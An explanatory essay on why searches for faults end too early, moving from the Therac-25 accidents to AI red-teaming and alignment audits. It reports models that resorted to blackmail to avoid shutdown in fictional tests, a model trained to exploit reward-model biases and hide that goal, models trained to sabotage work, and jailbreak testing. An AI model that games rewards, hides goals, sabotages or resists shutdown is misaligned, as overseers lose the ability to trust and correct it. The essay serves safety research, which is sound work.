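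The claimed safety gain shows what was wrong with ending the investigation at the switches. If the switches accounted for half the risk of an overdose, making them 100,000 times safer would cut the total risk only by half. AECL could claim a large improvement for the whole machine only if it knew that nothing else was likely to cause an overdose, and it had not established that.

The accidents are only partly a case of satisfaction of search. AECL had found a real weakness, and having something to fix probably made it easier to stop looking. But the engineers never confirmed that the switches had caused the Hamilton accident, so they were also settling on a first explanation, like the auditors with a wrong hypothesis. The software faults were also hard to find, since each depended on split-second timing or fast typing. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors, which is a problem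 of scope.

Masking had helped hide one of the faults for years. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the software error behind the Tyler accidents, but its separate safety circuits prevented an overdose, so the error only blew fuses. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection, so the same error could kill. Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing each software flaw as it was found had not made the machine safe. AECL's eventual plan added hardware protection that worked independently of the software and so also guarded against undiscovered faults.

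### Where accident investigations stop

An investigator can always ask what caused a cause. A pump fails because a seal wore out, the seal wore out because nobody replaced it, and nobody replaced it because the company had cut its maintenance staff. Rasmussen (1990), in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents*, pointed out that investigators therefore need a stopping rule, although they seldom state one. They tend to stop when the information runs out, when they reach a familiar event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they see something they know how to fix. Where they stop also depends on the purpose of the inquiry, and someone who wants to assign blame will tend to stop at a person who could have acted differently.

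Investigators also tend to find the kinds of cause that their manuals cover. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight investigation manuals and found that all of them relied on similar assumptions about how accidents happen. Coverage targets in general have the same limitation, since a team can complete every item on a list that leaves out the category it needs.

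In a follow-up the next year, *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix*, the same researchers interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which a practical remedy was already available. Most of the obstacles the investigators described were organisational rather than errors of thinking. The interviews can't show how often investigators overlook a cause, because people can't report what they didn't notice.

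Stopping at a fixable cause may be reasonable if the aim is to prevent the same accident next month. But tracing one chain of causes further back would not necessarily have helped with the Therac-25. AECL could have asked why its engineers chose a weak switch design, and why nobody had questioned it, without finding the fault in the counter. Finding that fault required going back to the overdose and asking what else could have caused one.

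An organisation that wants to know why a search ended early can ask the investigators what they would do with another week. If they immediately name other things to check, they probably ran out of time or money. If they are confident that nothing is left, they may have made a search error, and a fresh reviewer could check whether they are right. Legal liability is harder to detect as a reason for stopping, because a company facing lawsuits has reasons to prefer a cause it can describe as fixed, and its staff may not say so. Giving an outside investigator the same evidence would help. A short search can also be sensible because of cost. Schneier (2007) argued in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?* that there is no real point in uncovering flaws nobody will fix.

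## Red-teaming and auditing AI models

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it can fail. In an alignment audit, auditors investigate whether an AI model has goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend. People can ask a chatbot almost anything, in any language, so testers can't try every input.

A search for problems in an AI model can end early when testers find one jailbreak (an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse) and the developer blocks it. It can also end early when auditors accept the first explanation of odd behaviour, or when a developer fixes one visible problem and then treats the model as safe. AI researchers have warned of versions of all three, but they did not use the term "satisfaction of search", and their experiments did not test for it directly.

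### Blocking one jailbreak

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some testers with limited time "repeatedly probed models in the same risk area" because harmful answers were easy to get there. The researchers warned that areas that are harder to attack "may remain completely untested".

These testers kept searching, but for problems similar to those they had already found. This resembles perceptual set, in which a first find leads people to look for similar things, but limited time is a simpler explanation. Testers recruited from the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and anyone who wants results that quickly has good reason to keep looking where they come easily. Experts with more time, including some who worked for six or seven months, explored other risks in more detail.

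Suppose testers report 300 harmful answers, all about weapons, and the developer fixes them all by blocking the jailbreak that produced them. Someone reading the report still can't tell whether the model is safe on fraud or whether nobody tested it for fraud. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports name any significant risk areas the testers knowingly left out. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance similarly required penetration testers to explain any kind of attack they skipped.

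Developers often judge a fix by comparing attack success rates before and after it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why such comparisons can mislead. Despite the name, the rate usually measures the share of harmful requests that succeed, not the share of attacks. Some studies try each request once, while others count a request as a success if any of many tries gets through. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method's score allowed 392 responses to each request and the older one's allowed only one. Even if each try had just a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries would be

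1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> ≈ 98%.

The same arithmetic applies to retesting. Suppose a fix cuts the chance that any one try succeeds from 10% to 1%. A tester who tries each request once will see a tenfold improvement, but an attacker who tries a request 392 times will still almost always succeed.

Mistakes in scoring can also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each comply with half of all harmful requests, and an automated judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each model, it could report attack success rates of 60% and 46%. A fix that changes the style of a model's answers might shift the score in the same way without making the model safer. They accept that red-teaming is often useful as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible and needs no success rate. But other failures may remain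 after that one is blocked.

A fixed set of test questions gives testers a coverage target, but it tends to miss rare failures. If a model fails on one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical queries has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A service that handles a million queries a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches instead for whole categories of ordinary queries, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. One AI model proposes categories, and a second writes realistic queries that fit them. A third scores the tested model's answers by how badly they break a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist". The search then concentrates on the worst-scoring categories and leaves out queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. The researchers tested seven models against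 12 principles and found many unexpected failures. For example, one model asked to predict the future of technology answered that AI would rule humanity.

Both of their search methods beat random sampling. However, the researchers scored each method by the single worst category it found, so the results show how quickly the search reaches one bad failure, not what share of the failures it finds. One of the methods builds new categories from what the worst answers so far have in common, which biases it towards categories similar to those it has already found. To counteract this, it also tries random categories.

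### Accepting one explanation

Suppose a chatbot adds chocolate to a sushi recipe and, when an auditor asks why, says that chocolate adds depth of flavour. The auditor could conclude that the chatbot has a quirk about food and stop investigating.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model that behaved like this because it had learned to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the AI systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had taught it that reward models have 52 fictional biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, and it went on to exploit the other five too, which showed that it had learned the general goal. They also trained it not to admit having this goal.

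Four teams then investigated the model in an auditing game, without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After the teams had investigated freely, the organisers showed each one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and for any other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams won after finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the full list there or get it from the model. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, did not win.

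The game showed that auditors can trace one odd behaviour to the cause it shares with 51 others. It could not show whether explaining one problem makes auditors miss another with a different cause, because the researchers had planted only one objective. Asking the teams for further behaviours may also have kept them searching when they would otherwise have stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that real models may not come with a small set of data that explains everything.

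People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic reported giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single investigator agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. This is closer to the error of the financial auditors who started from a wrong explanation than to satisfaction of search. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agents, so the results may overstate their ability.

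According to the reading-group notes by Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the pooling agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. If each report had an independent 13% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup> ≈ 75%.

The pooled answer did worse than this because the pooling agent had to recognise a right answer when one appeared among the ten reports. On average, only one or two of the ten would be right, and the others might be just as confident. An agent that accepted only answers given by at least two reports would have the right answer available just 38% of the time.

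When auditors examine many different models, shared blind spots can further lower the chance that at least one of several runs finds the problem. Suppose an agent has a 26% chance of finding the problem in half of the models and no chance in the rest. Its average is still 13%, but ten runs on one randomly chosen model would include a right answer only about 48% of the time. This effect cannot explain the gap in Anthropic's game, which used a single model.

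A later audit shows how pooling can lose a correct finding. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested five models, three of which they had trained to openly sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations. Its summaries of single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations, many showing milder misbehaviour. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all three within two hours.

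Anthropic's July 2025 work included another agent, which searched broadly instead of following one lead. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that people had to review. According to Boyer, the agent tried each of 255 starting instructions twice, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations. A broad search avoids settling on one explanation too soon, but it leaves most of the judging to reviewers, and a filter like this could drop a subtle problem.

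### When auditors start from earlier findings

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of auditing games, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent had to keep a log of its observations and a list of possible behaviours. It also had to produce a fixed amount of text before it could submit up to ten guesses, so it could not quit after its first find.

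Earlier findings still narrowed the agent's search. It identified 35.5% of the planted behaviours when it could only chat with the models, but 30.9% when it could also read summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. In runs where it read the summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri. It found excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, up from 17 without them, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

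Developers who started from ChatGPT's code review narrowed their search in a similar way. But Petri often suggested problems that nobody had planted, such as a drive for self-preservation, so AuditBench was not a clean test of satisfaction of search. The agent also sometimes had the right evidence but settled on the wrong explanation. Petri's summaries of one model directly described its enthusiasm growing during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

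The models may also have had flaws that predated the training. An agent that reported one of these but missed the planted behaviour would lose the game. The success rates don't separate such cases from audits that found nothing.

Researchers could measure satisfaction of search by adapting the radiologists' design. They would plant behaviours A and B in one model and only B in another, then compare how often auditors find B. They would first have to check that B is equally strong in both models, because training in A might weaken or mask it. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall from 60% to 45% would take roughly 170 audits of each model. AI agents make this practical, and AuditBench already involved 896 audits for every set of tools.

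### Fixing one visible problem

In tests built around fictional dilemmas, older Claude models sometimes misbehaved badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well. This cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also reasoned about ethics cut it to about 3%, and training on more of these answers cut it to about 1%.

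The problem had almost disappeared on that test, but training on similar cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is likely to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". The training also makes the remaining problem harder to detect, because the test that first revealed it now gives a good result. The quick fix to the shop's sales report hid the lost orders in the same way.

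The researchers got better results with a less direct approach, training the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the training data, and it also did better in the separate audit.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak. But it can be hard to know whether a problem is narrow. A developer could follow the financial auditors' rule of not assuming that it is, and test the fix on cases left out of the training.

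In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built this into a competition in which AI agents developed fixes for ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, mostly in small models. Each fix had to improve results on three to five tests at once. The jailbreak tests covered three kinds of attack, so blocking one kind was not enough.

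The scoring used a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root. Suppose a fix closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on the third. The ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0)<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring fix also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This is good evidence for using several varied tests, but the unseen test measured the same kind of failure as the others. A model that passes it may still have a different problem that nobody has thought to test for.

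Some AI-safety writers worry about a related effect on decisions about releasing a model. If company leaders and officials can easily understand a safety problem, they may hold a model back until researchers solve it. Other problems are obscure or hard to explain. Solving the obvious problems could therefore speed up the release of a model that still has the obscure ones. On this view, the most valuable work is making the obscure problems easier for decision-makers to see.

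This is an argument about decision-makers, not evidence of a search bias. The researchers may know about the remaining problems even if the people in charge do not. The argument also assumes that leaders would delay a release over a problem they understood, which critics doubt. Another objection is that work on obvious problems can build the skills needed to solve obscure ones.

### When one failure is enough

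Testers can rightly stop after finding one serious failure if the developer will withhold the model because of it. In the sabotage game, the human auditor wrote of the three saboteurs, "Would try hard to block broad deployment." A longer list of faults would not have changed that recommendation. Testers could use the time saved to test another model.

The argument depends on the developer withholding the model. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release. Developers proposed or made fixes instead, and outsiders often could not tell whether these were sufficient. Feffer and colleagues also note that a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outside testers often lack the power to block one.

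A developer may also withhold a model only temporarily, planning to repair it and then release it. If testers report only one failure, any others still have to be found later, so the repaired version needs a full search, not just a retest of the known failure.
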